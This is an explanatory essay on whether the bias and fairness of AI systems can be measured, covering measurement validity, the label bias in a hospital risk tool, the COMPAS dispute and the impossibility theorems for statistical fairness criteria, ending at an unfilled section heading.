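# Can the bias, fairness and democratic quality of AI systems be measured?

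## What it takes to measure a contested idea

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. Some of this work resembles ordinary engineering, such as timing how long a language model (the kind of AI that produces text in chatbots) takes to answer, or counting how many sums it gets right. But companies, regulators and the public also want to know whether a system is biased, treats people fairly, favours one political side, is safe, or is good for democracy. Some laws already require such findings. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*).

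Nobody can read fairness off a system the way one reads a time off a stopwatch. To show why, Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with something easy, a person's height. Even here someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right thing to measure for a person who uses a wheelchair. After that, each reading differs a little from the truth:

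ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height, ĥₙ the nth reading and εₙ its error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. If they lean one way, averaging does not help. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do it more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles would still be wrong, and wrong by different amounts for each sex.

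Fairness cannot be observed directly, so an evaluator has to infer it from things that can be, such as who received a loan or what a chatbot wrote about a group. People also dispute what the word means. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave such ideas their name and described them as concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Democracy was one of his examples. To some it means chiefly that a majority can choose and remove governments, to others that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching political leadership, and to others still that citizens take a continuous part in political life at all levels. He found two readings of social justice, one that rewards merit and one that secures a worthwhile life for everyone who cooperates. Two people who hold different readings can agree on every fact about a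 hiring decision and still disagree about whether it was just.

### From an idea to a number

Social scientists have measured disputed ideas for decades. Political scientists, for instance, score countries on democracy. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of work. They adapt a four-level scheme from *Measurement Validity* (2002), by the political scientists Adcock and Collier.

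The scheme starts from the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. Someone selects a systematised concept from that range, an explicit definition that ties the idea to observable things. The next step, operationalisation, turns this definition into measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers or scoring rules. Applying the instruments produces the measurements, or scores.

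Wallach and colleagues work through the example of a company that wants to know how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. "Demeaning" and "social groups" are broad terms, so the evaluators first choose the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then choose a definition of demeaning text, such as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too abstract to use for counting, so they turn to research in sociolinguistics and social psychology, where they find recurring patterns: likening a group to an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, likening it to an object, and likening it to a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a whole number that records how often the pattern occurs in one output. The definition also needs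 a rule for combining the indicators, which in this case is to add them up.

Evaluators build an instrument only at this stage. Their choice of annotators matters. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The evaluators write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilot studies and look for places where the annotators disagree. When they apply the instrument, an output in which an annotator finds two comparisons with animals and one with a disease scores 3, and the chatbot's total is the sum of the scores for all its outputs. This method gives every pattern the same weight, so a comparison with a disease counts no more than a comparison with a chair. Equal weighting is a judgement about harm, and readers can't detect it from the total alone.

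The total also depends on which outputs the evaluators collect. A random sample of ordinary conversations shows what a typical user is likely to see, while outputs from people who try to provoke the chatbot are more useful to an engineer building a filter. A chatbot that has not been released has no ordinary conversations to sample, so evaluators often simulate users and then have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones. Reusing messages that people sent to another chatbot does not solve the problem, because what people type depends on what the chatbot has just told them.

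The definition should be kept apart from the instrument mainly because different people are competent to criticise each. A disabled reader can object that the definition leaves out a familiar insult, calling disabled people "inspirational", but would have a hard time finding that omission in a classifier. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often build the instrument without first defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers without telling them precisely what a stereotype was, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, each a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. More than half rested on a contested definition or on none, and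 for a little under half the developers had published neither argument nor evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure.

### Reliability and validity

The first of two questions about any score is how reliable it is, meaning how far it stays the same when someone repeats the measurement on fresh items or with different scorers. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a lack of reliability with the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. His school used a "value-added" model, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and it gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The jump is much more likely to reflect something other than his teaching, though teaching could in principle change that much in a year.

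Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists call such a concept a "construct", hence the phrase "construct validity". AI evaluation draws on two fields that use the word "validity" differently. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), computer scientists tend to ask whether a model meets a predefined, noise-free metric, whereas social scientists ask whether the metric captures the idea at all. Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for validity into seven kinds.

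A measurement has *face validity* if it looks plausible. A colleague who reads through the list of demeaning patterns and finds no slurs on it can quickly tell that something is wrong. This check is subjective, and passing it proves little. A measurement has *content validity* if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because it would rank a wealthy artist with a small income far too low.

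Other evidence comes from comparing one measurement with another. *Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with trusted measures of the same thing, so it is the check to use when two tests of bias disagree. The teacher Sarah Wysocki received a low value-added score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Agreement can also mislead, because two tools that both treat arrests as crimes will agree and share the same mistake. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not follow some other concept more closely than it should. If the count of demeaning text rises and falls exactly with the amount of merely hostile text, the annotators are probably counting hostility.

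A good measure should also fit with other facts about the world. *Predictive validity* means that it helps predict related facts that weren't used to construct it. Taller people generally weigh more, for example, so a sound measure of height should give some idea of weight. *Hypothesis validity* means that its results support what researchers already have reason to believe. If demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, outputs with high counts of it should draw more complaints. The line between the two is blurred, and some traditions merge them.

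*Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people use the scores. Samuel Messick, the Educational Testing Service researcher who introduced the idea, argued that these consequences are part of validity rather than a separate moral matter, because using a measure changes what it measures. For example, when school districts tied jobs and money to value-added scores, teachers had reason to teach to the test. Once teachers drill for the test, a rise in test scores is weaker evidence of good teaching.

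Validity under these checks is a matter of degree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) stresses that validity belongs to a particular use of the scores, not to the test itself. A count of demeaning text that is good enough for comparing two chatbots may be useless for deciding which individual messages to block.

### A tool that predicted cost in place of need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients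 at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had data on the tool's inputs, its predictions, the target it predicted and the patients' later health.

The tool did not use race as an input, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score.

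The cause was that the developers wanted to find need but trained the model to predict next year's medical spending. Sick people do cost more, so spending has face validity as a measure of need. But the American health system spends on average $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to discrimination, lower trust in doctors and barriers that come with poverty. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are. This model's predictions were accurate. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only calibration for cost, meaning whether patients with the same score later cost the same regardless of race, would have found almost nothing wrong.

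Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap in health between Black and White patients. Wherever a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from the swapping simulation, though people often quote them, as Ragnedda and Ruiu do, as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure of need. The researchers tested an actual change of target separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. Among the patients at highest risk, the Black share was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The share nearly doubled, but the increase was much smaller than in the simulation.

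The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Statisticians now treat the case as a standard example of "label bias", where the label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it this way.

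The case also shows how a model differs from a system. The model turned insurance claims into a score. The system was the model together with the software, instructions, people and setting in which the hospital used it, including the cut-off at the 97th percentile and a second one at the 55th, above which primary care doctors decided whether to enrol a patient. (Wallach and colleagues use "system" more narrowly, for models and software.) Because doctors could have corrected the scores, testing the model alone could not have shown what happened to patients. In practice, the doctors corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that ignored race and picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. If the same number of people had been enrolled by predicted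 chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

### Can anyone measure what people dispute?

In the hospital's case most people would accept, once they saw the figures, that cost was a bad stand-in for illness. Fairness is harder, and a sceptic can argue that measuring it is hopeless from the start:

1. Nobody can measure a thing until people agree on what it is.
2. People do not agree on what fairness is, and no argument will bring them to agree.
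3. So nobody can measure fairness.

Gallie gives the best support for the claim that the disagreement will last. He imagined a championship in a game something like skittles, in which each team has its own style, favoring speed, direction or spin. There are no judges or points, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays best. Gallie wrote that a points system would be "difficult, if not impossible" to run, since there is no general principle for weighing speed against direction. He also thought the supporters really disagree, rather than using one word for several different games, because every team models its play on the same admired example but values different things in it. Similarly, people arguing about fairness often point to the same clear cases of unfair treatment but draw different lessons from them.

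The demand for prior agreement is the weaker part of the argument, although some respectable traditions of measurement do require a single accepted understanding of a concept before a measure of it can count as valid. Jacobs and Wallach follow traditions that require less. They hold that an evaluator has to state which understanding a measure uses, but others don't have to share it. Two people who disagree about whether shoes count toward height can each measure it correctly and understand each other's numbers, as long as each says which rule they used. Similarly, an evaluator can report that a system is unfair in a stated sense, and someone who rejects that sense can still check whether the report is true.

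This reply succeeds, I think most readers will grant, against the claim that nothing can be measured, but it costs something.

 

The evaluator has measured one reading of fairness, and no such score can support the unqualified claim that "this system is fair." Reporting a separate score for each reading would not satisfy the partisans Gallie describes either, since each holds that their own reading is the proper one. Stating a definition also does not guarantee that anyone can measure it. Jacobs and Wallach mention four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity, and the usual statistical comparisons between groups might capture one or two of them.

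Another objection concerns who gets to state the definitions that make measurement possible. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that choosing a measure is a way of governing, usually a hidden one. If a firm measures the quality of its employees by their average salary over three years, existing pay gaps between the sexes and races affect its next round of promotions without anyone having to decide that they should. Once a system has been labelled "fair" under a narrow definition, people may also take the unequal outcomes it produces to be fair. In The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan give the example of software that sorts public comments on a proposed regulation by "relevance". Officials used to decide for themselves which comments deserved attention, and others could challenge those decisions. With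 the software, the decisions depend largely on a definition that an outside vendor may have written.

Branford and Kraft extend the worry to benchmarks. They argue that developers who top the rankings gain citations, trust and customers. As competitive models grow more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to well-funded laboratories, while everyone else builds models to score well on the popular tests. Branford and Kraft rely more on a theory of structural injustice and a few telling cases than on data about who has lost out, but the mechanism is plausible.

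None of this proves the sceptic right. Control over a definition matters because scores have effects, but an institution that refuses to define fairness still selects patients or sorts comments by some rule, which nobody has written down. Jacobs and Mulligan therefore want agencies to open the definitions to public comment, expert review and joint design, above all where software turns a vague legal word into a cut-off or decides which kind of error is worse. AI has made it easy to produce new operationalisations, as *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) observes, but deciding which of them answers the question still takes theory and knowledge of the setting. Consultation will not always end in agreement either. Where two groups want incompatible things from the word "fair", someone has to choose between them, and the score will leave out the losing group's complaint.

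## Fairness between groups: the statistical criteria and why they conflict

Most numerical tests of fairness compare groups of people, starting with a count of correct and incorrect predictions in each group. Suppose a tool predicts whether a person will have some outcome, such as repaying a loan or committing another crime, and flags everyone it expects to have it. Once the outcomes are known, each person belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the tool flagged them and whether they had the outcome.

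| | Has the outcome | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" means only that the tool predicted the outcome, which can be good or bad news for the person. Four shares follow from the cells:

- The base rate, p = (TP + FN) / everyone, is the share of a group that truly has the outcome.
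- The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. The false negative rate, FNR, is 1 − TPR.
- The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags.
- The positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, whereas the predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. A defendant who will never reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge assessing a flagged defendant needs the predictive value.

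### The criteria

Each criterion of group fairness requires a share of this kind to be the same in two groups, a and b. In the formulas, Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags them, S is their risk score and G is their group. The vertical bar means "given".

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the tool to flag both groups at the same rate:

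P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The impact ratio in audits of hiring tools is this comparison written as a fraction. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome, which helps to explain its place in many legal frameworks. Its weakness is that a tool that never makes a mistake will fail the test if base rates differ between groups.

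Equal error rates, or "equalised odds", requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

This criterion reflects the idea that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Checking it requires reliable records of who had the outcome.

Calibration concerns the score, before anyone draws a line between high and low. For every score s, people with that score must have the outcome equally often in both groups:

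P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A stricter version adds that the share must equal the score, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome.

Equal predictive value sounds like the same requirement, but it concerns only the flag:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

A tool's scores can be calibrated in two groups while its flags are right more often in one group than in the other. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more, and the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9. Calibration means that 60% of people who score 0.6 and 90% of people who score 0.9 have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. In group a, 50 of the 100 flagged people score 0.6 and 50 score 0.9, so 30 + 45 = 75 have the outcome. In group b, 90 score 0.6 and 10 score 0.9, so 54 + 9 = 63 have it. The predictive value of a flag is therefore 75% in group a and 63%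 in group b. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) mistakenly treated equal predictive value as a consequence of calibration, and the longer version of the paper corrected this a year later.

Other definitions of fairness concern individuals rather than group averages. One requires that similar individuals get similar treatment, and another that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

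### One formula, two groups

A little algebra ties the shares together. In a group of N people, the tool rightly flags TP = p × N × TPR of them and wrongly flags FP = (1 − p) × N × FPR. By the definition of predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the expressions for TP and FP into this equation and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the conflict:

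FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both groups. The last two factors then multiply to 0.4. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, p / (1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 40%. In a group with a base rate of 0.25, p / (1 − p) is a third, so the false positive rate is 13.3%. Counting the people in each group gives the same rates.

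| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 150 |
| Missed | 200 | 100 |
| All flags (60% are right) | 500 | 250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 100 / 750 = 13.3% |

The tool finds the same share of each group's cases, and its flags are equally reliable in both groups. But it is three times as likely to flag a blameless person in group a as in group b. An engineer could close the gap by wrongly flagging another 200 people in group b, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 40%. Only 150 of the 450 flags in group b would then be right, and nobody in group a would be better off.

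### The COMPAS dispute

This algebra became a public issue through COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Harvard's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reproduces the central figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

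Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues, a separate team, found the scores well calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that ProPublica and its critics had all measured correctly. The scores were approximately calibrated and predictive value was similar for both groups at the relevant cut-offs, but the error rates differed widely. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as higher risk. Some critics thought this cut-off was too low and preferred 7, but a large gap in error rates remained there too.

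The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With ProPublica's error rates, the identity gives predictive values of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close enough for Northpointe's purpose. The identity also explains why the false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6. COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black reoffenders, which contributes a factor of almost 1.4, and the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants partly offsets these two factors. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but they didn't fix its exact size.

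Equal error rates would have moved the gap to the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. If COMPAS had had a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 34% for both groups, roughly midway between the real figures, about 65% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, against 54% of flagged white defendants. A white defendant could then complain that the label overstated the risk.

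ProPublica and Northpointe used different definitions of "biased", and more data could not have settled which was right. The choice of definition matters for defendants. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high score the longer of two penalties. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and penalties a year apart, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Both sides also relied on arrest records, so any bias in policing would affect both sets of figures.

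### How general the conflict is

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores without a cut-off. It set three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group in the strict sense, the average score of people with the outcome must be the same in both groups, and the average score of people without the outcome must also be the same in both groups. The last two, called balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

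A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if y = 0 and x = 1, which means that the scores are always right. All three conditions can therefore hold together only in the theorem's two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it. One way to meet the conditions is then to give everyone the same score, though such scores are useless. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's hunches as well as a computer's output.

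Chouldechova's result is the counterpart for tools that flag people. When base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal positive predictive value can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Writers usually list the same two exceptions, but the identity behind the result also allows a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its positive predictive value is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, whatever the base rates, and it may still miss the same share of cases in each. Few real tools avoid false positives entirely.

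Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. A tool flags a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of a group, where p is the group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates, the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The shares can match only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, and when TPR equals FPR the flag carries no information. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, illustrate this with an imaginary bank. Among its mortgage applicants, 10% of the younger workers and 33% of the more experienced ones would repay on time. In both groups, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The bank meets both criteria, but its selection is no better than a random draw.

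### Accepting small gaps

The impossibility of exact equality may not matter much in practice, because few people would call a tool unfair over a gap of half a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores can nearly satisfy their conditions only when the situation nearly matches one of the exceptions, but they did not work out how close that match must be for the margins a practitioner would accept.

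Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, took up that question. They began with an easier trio, replacing predictive value with accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. If γ is the gap one tolerates and d the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can work is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this comes to 75%. There is no such simple formula for predictive value, so they used a computer to count the workable combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations still worked where base rates differed by less than 20 points.

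They then used 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. For each task, a program searched for a list of people that kept all three gaps within the margin without lowering the predictive value, which they capped at 70%. Of the 16 comparisons in their main results, the search succeeded at every list length in eight, at some lengths in six and at none in two. In the diabetes data, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, it succeeded only for lists of 5% to 10% of the patients. A small difference in base rates did not guarantee success, since one of the two failures was the Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 6.4 points apart (4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys).

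These findings weaken the pessimistic reading of the theorems, but with two reservations. First, the program picked its lists knowing who had the outcome. This proves that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. Second, a margin in percentage points is easier to meet when a tool flags few people. In the worked example, cutting the true positive rate from 60% to 20% lowers the false positive rates to 13.3% and 4.4%. The gap falls from 27 points to 9, but people without the outcome are still three times as likely to be flagged if they are in group a. ProPublica reported a ratio of this kind.

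Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, prefer to keep all the conflicting measures because each reflects a moral view that some people hold. They want researchers to work out how much inconsistency is acceptable. Reporting every measure keeps the losing side's complaint visible, but a court still has to choose one cut-off, and that choice determines the size of the gap between groups on each measure.

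### How much unfairness there is to share out

Two results from 2026 say more about the amounts. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, add up the departures from calibration and from balance, weighting each by how many people it affects and how well both groups are represented there. For a yes-or-no outcome they prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)]

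The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The bracket measures how much more common group a is among people with the outcome than among people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

In the worked example, group a contains 500 of the 750 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,250 without it, so the bracket in the identity is 0.667 − 0.4 = 0.267. Overall, 60% of flagged people and 24% of unflagged people have the outcome, and using these shares as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.204. The budget is therefore 0.204 × 0.267 = 0.054. The gap in false positive rates accounts for 0.014 of this. The other 0.040 comes from a gap that equal predictive value does not capture: 40% of the unflagged people in group a have the outcome, compared with 13.3% in group b.

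If the budget is zero, either the error is zero or the base rates are equal, which proves the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The identity also implies that an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another, while one that lowers accuracy increases the budget. In tests on the COMPAS data, standard methods for repairing one measure tended to worsen another and increase the budget. Better prediction reduces the budget, contrary to the common belief that accuracy and fairness always conflict.

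The result covers two groups and assumes that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. In the sum, a bias against group a at one score can cancel a bias in its favour at another, so a small total does not show that each person got a fair score. The conflict does not always arise when outcomes lie on a continuous scale. Elzayn and Goldin imagine an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a tool that predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Calibration and balance both hold exactly, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups have different average outcomes.

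*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), named after the game's slogan about catching them all, proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that a tool is fair. Its criteria compare the average of some quantity between the groups, such as the share of people flagged. The difference between the two groups' data can be represented as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion registers only the part of the arrow that lies along its direction, so if a tool satisfies every criterion on the list, the arrow is at right angles to all of them. But as long as the groups' data differ, the arrow has some length, and a new criterion pointing along it will detect a violation. Adding that criterion doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

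The theorem assumes that the two groups' data differ and that the method of turning data into arrows never gives two different distributions the same arrow. The groups may still have equal base rates. The theorem's implications for fairness also depend on counting any difference between the groups' data as unfairness. If men and women in a dataset differ in average height, some criterion will register it, though few people would call that an injustice. Someone who can say which differences matter may need only a short list of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that finitely many tests can completely check a limited family of criteria, and that individual and causal notions of fairness lie outside their framework.

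They also recover the older results by letting the list grow without limit. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration in their full forms. However, satisfying one criterion may require only a small departure from another. COMPAS had a true positive rate about 28 percentage points above its false positive rate in each group, and the base rates differed by 12 points. With equal error rates and the same 28-point gap, the shares of Black and white defendants flagged would have differed by only about 3 points (0.12 × 0.28), compared with the actual difference of about 24.

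### Which criteria have to do with fairness?

The theorems create a dilemma only if fairness requires each criterion. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks it requires almost none of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he lists eleven criteria and looks for a prediction that is plainly fair but violates them.

Each person in his story receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads if it exceeds 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and the labels are not a stand-in for them. Suppose the coins fall as follows, with the share of heads for each label exactly matching the chance it states.

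| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The base rates are equal, so the usual source of conflict is missing, but the method still fails on demographic parity, both error rates, predictive value and every other criterion in the list except calibration. Hedden explains that room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls, and any honest predictor makes more mistakes on close calls. Since nobody was treated unfairly because of their room, he concludes that fairness does not require the ten criteria that the method failed.

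Rooms differ from races. People have not been oppressed because of their room, and their room does not affect their coin. Hedden grants this but replies that a single counterexample refutes the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. He also allows that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness, for example by suggesting that a tool relies on a proxy for race. A defender of equal error rates can still narrow the claim to groups whose membership shapes people's lives. The coin example does not refute that version, and whether it is true is a moral question about such groups.

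The example does not refute calibration, but that alone is no reason to require it. The argument for requiring it is that a score should be equally good evidence of risk whoever receives it. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, a judge who knew this would have reason to interpret the scores differently by race, and a judge who did not know would treat unequal risks as equal. Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, and he doubts that it is sufficient. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined supports his doubt, since its scores were close to calibrated for cost while it passed over sick Black patients.

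Some philosophers deny that fairness requires even calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. Benjamin Eva gives the counterexample of an insurer's tool that assigns drivers one of two scores based only on their credit rating. At one score, older drivers are safer than younger ones; at the other, they are more dangerous, and the errors cancel out. Eva judges the tool fair to both age groups. That verdict is hard to accept from the position of an older driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier younger driver and gains nothing from the leniency shown to older drivers with poor credit.

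*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) raises a deeper objection, that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 to equally many people in each of eight groups formed by race, age and sex. The scores are calibrated by race and by age. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, scores 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. Calibration by race doesn't establish what Emily's 8 means, because it doesn't show that race is the right group to place her in. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

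Calibrating a tool for more groups, and for their intersections, improves its predictions but does not remove the difficulty. For any imperfect tool, one can form a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. A calibrated tool's scores do mean the same on average for Black people and white people as groups, but Hu considers this little comfort to a person whose own score is misleading. By her argument, calibration is still useful for finding faults in a tool, but neither it nor any other group statistic can serve as a guarantee to individuals.

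Hedden holds that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and that the better remedy may then lie outside the tool, such as different cut-offs for different groups or wider social reform. He compares this to a city keeping a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers but cutting taxes on low incomes. He admits that such remedies are often politically infeasible, and that there can then be good reason to change or abandon a tool that is fair in itself. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". For COMPAS that is too strong if a court follows the two-penalty policy, because the gap in false positives then translates directly into months of punishment. But that effect depends on the court's policy, which cannot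 be inferred from the four cells.

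## Discrimination and injustice that error rates do not show

People often call a decision unfair for reasons other than its error rates. At least three such complaints could arise when a welfare office chooses whom to investigate. The office might investigate foreign applicants more often because they are foreign. It might investigate everyone who has lived at more than three addresses, a rule that names no group but burdens migrants more if they move house more often. Or it might investigate every group at the same rate and with the same accuracy, but for an unjust purpose, such as frightening people out of claiming money they are legally entitled to.

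### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

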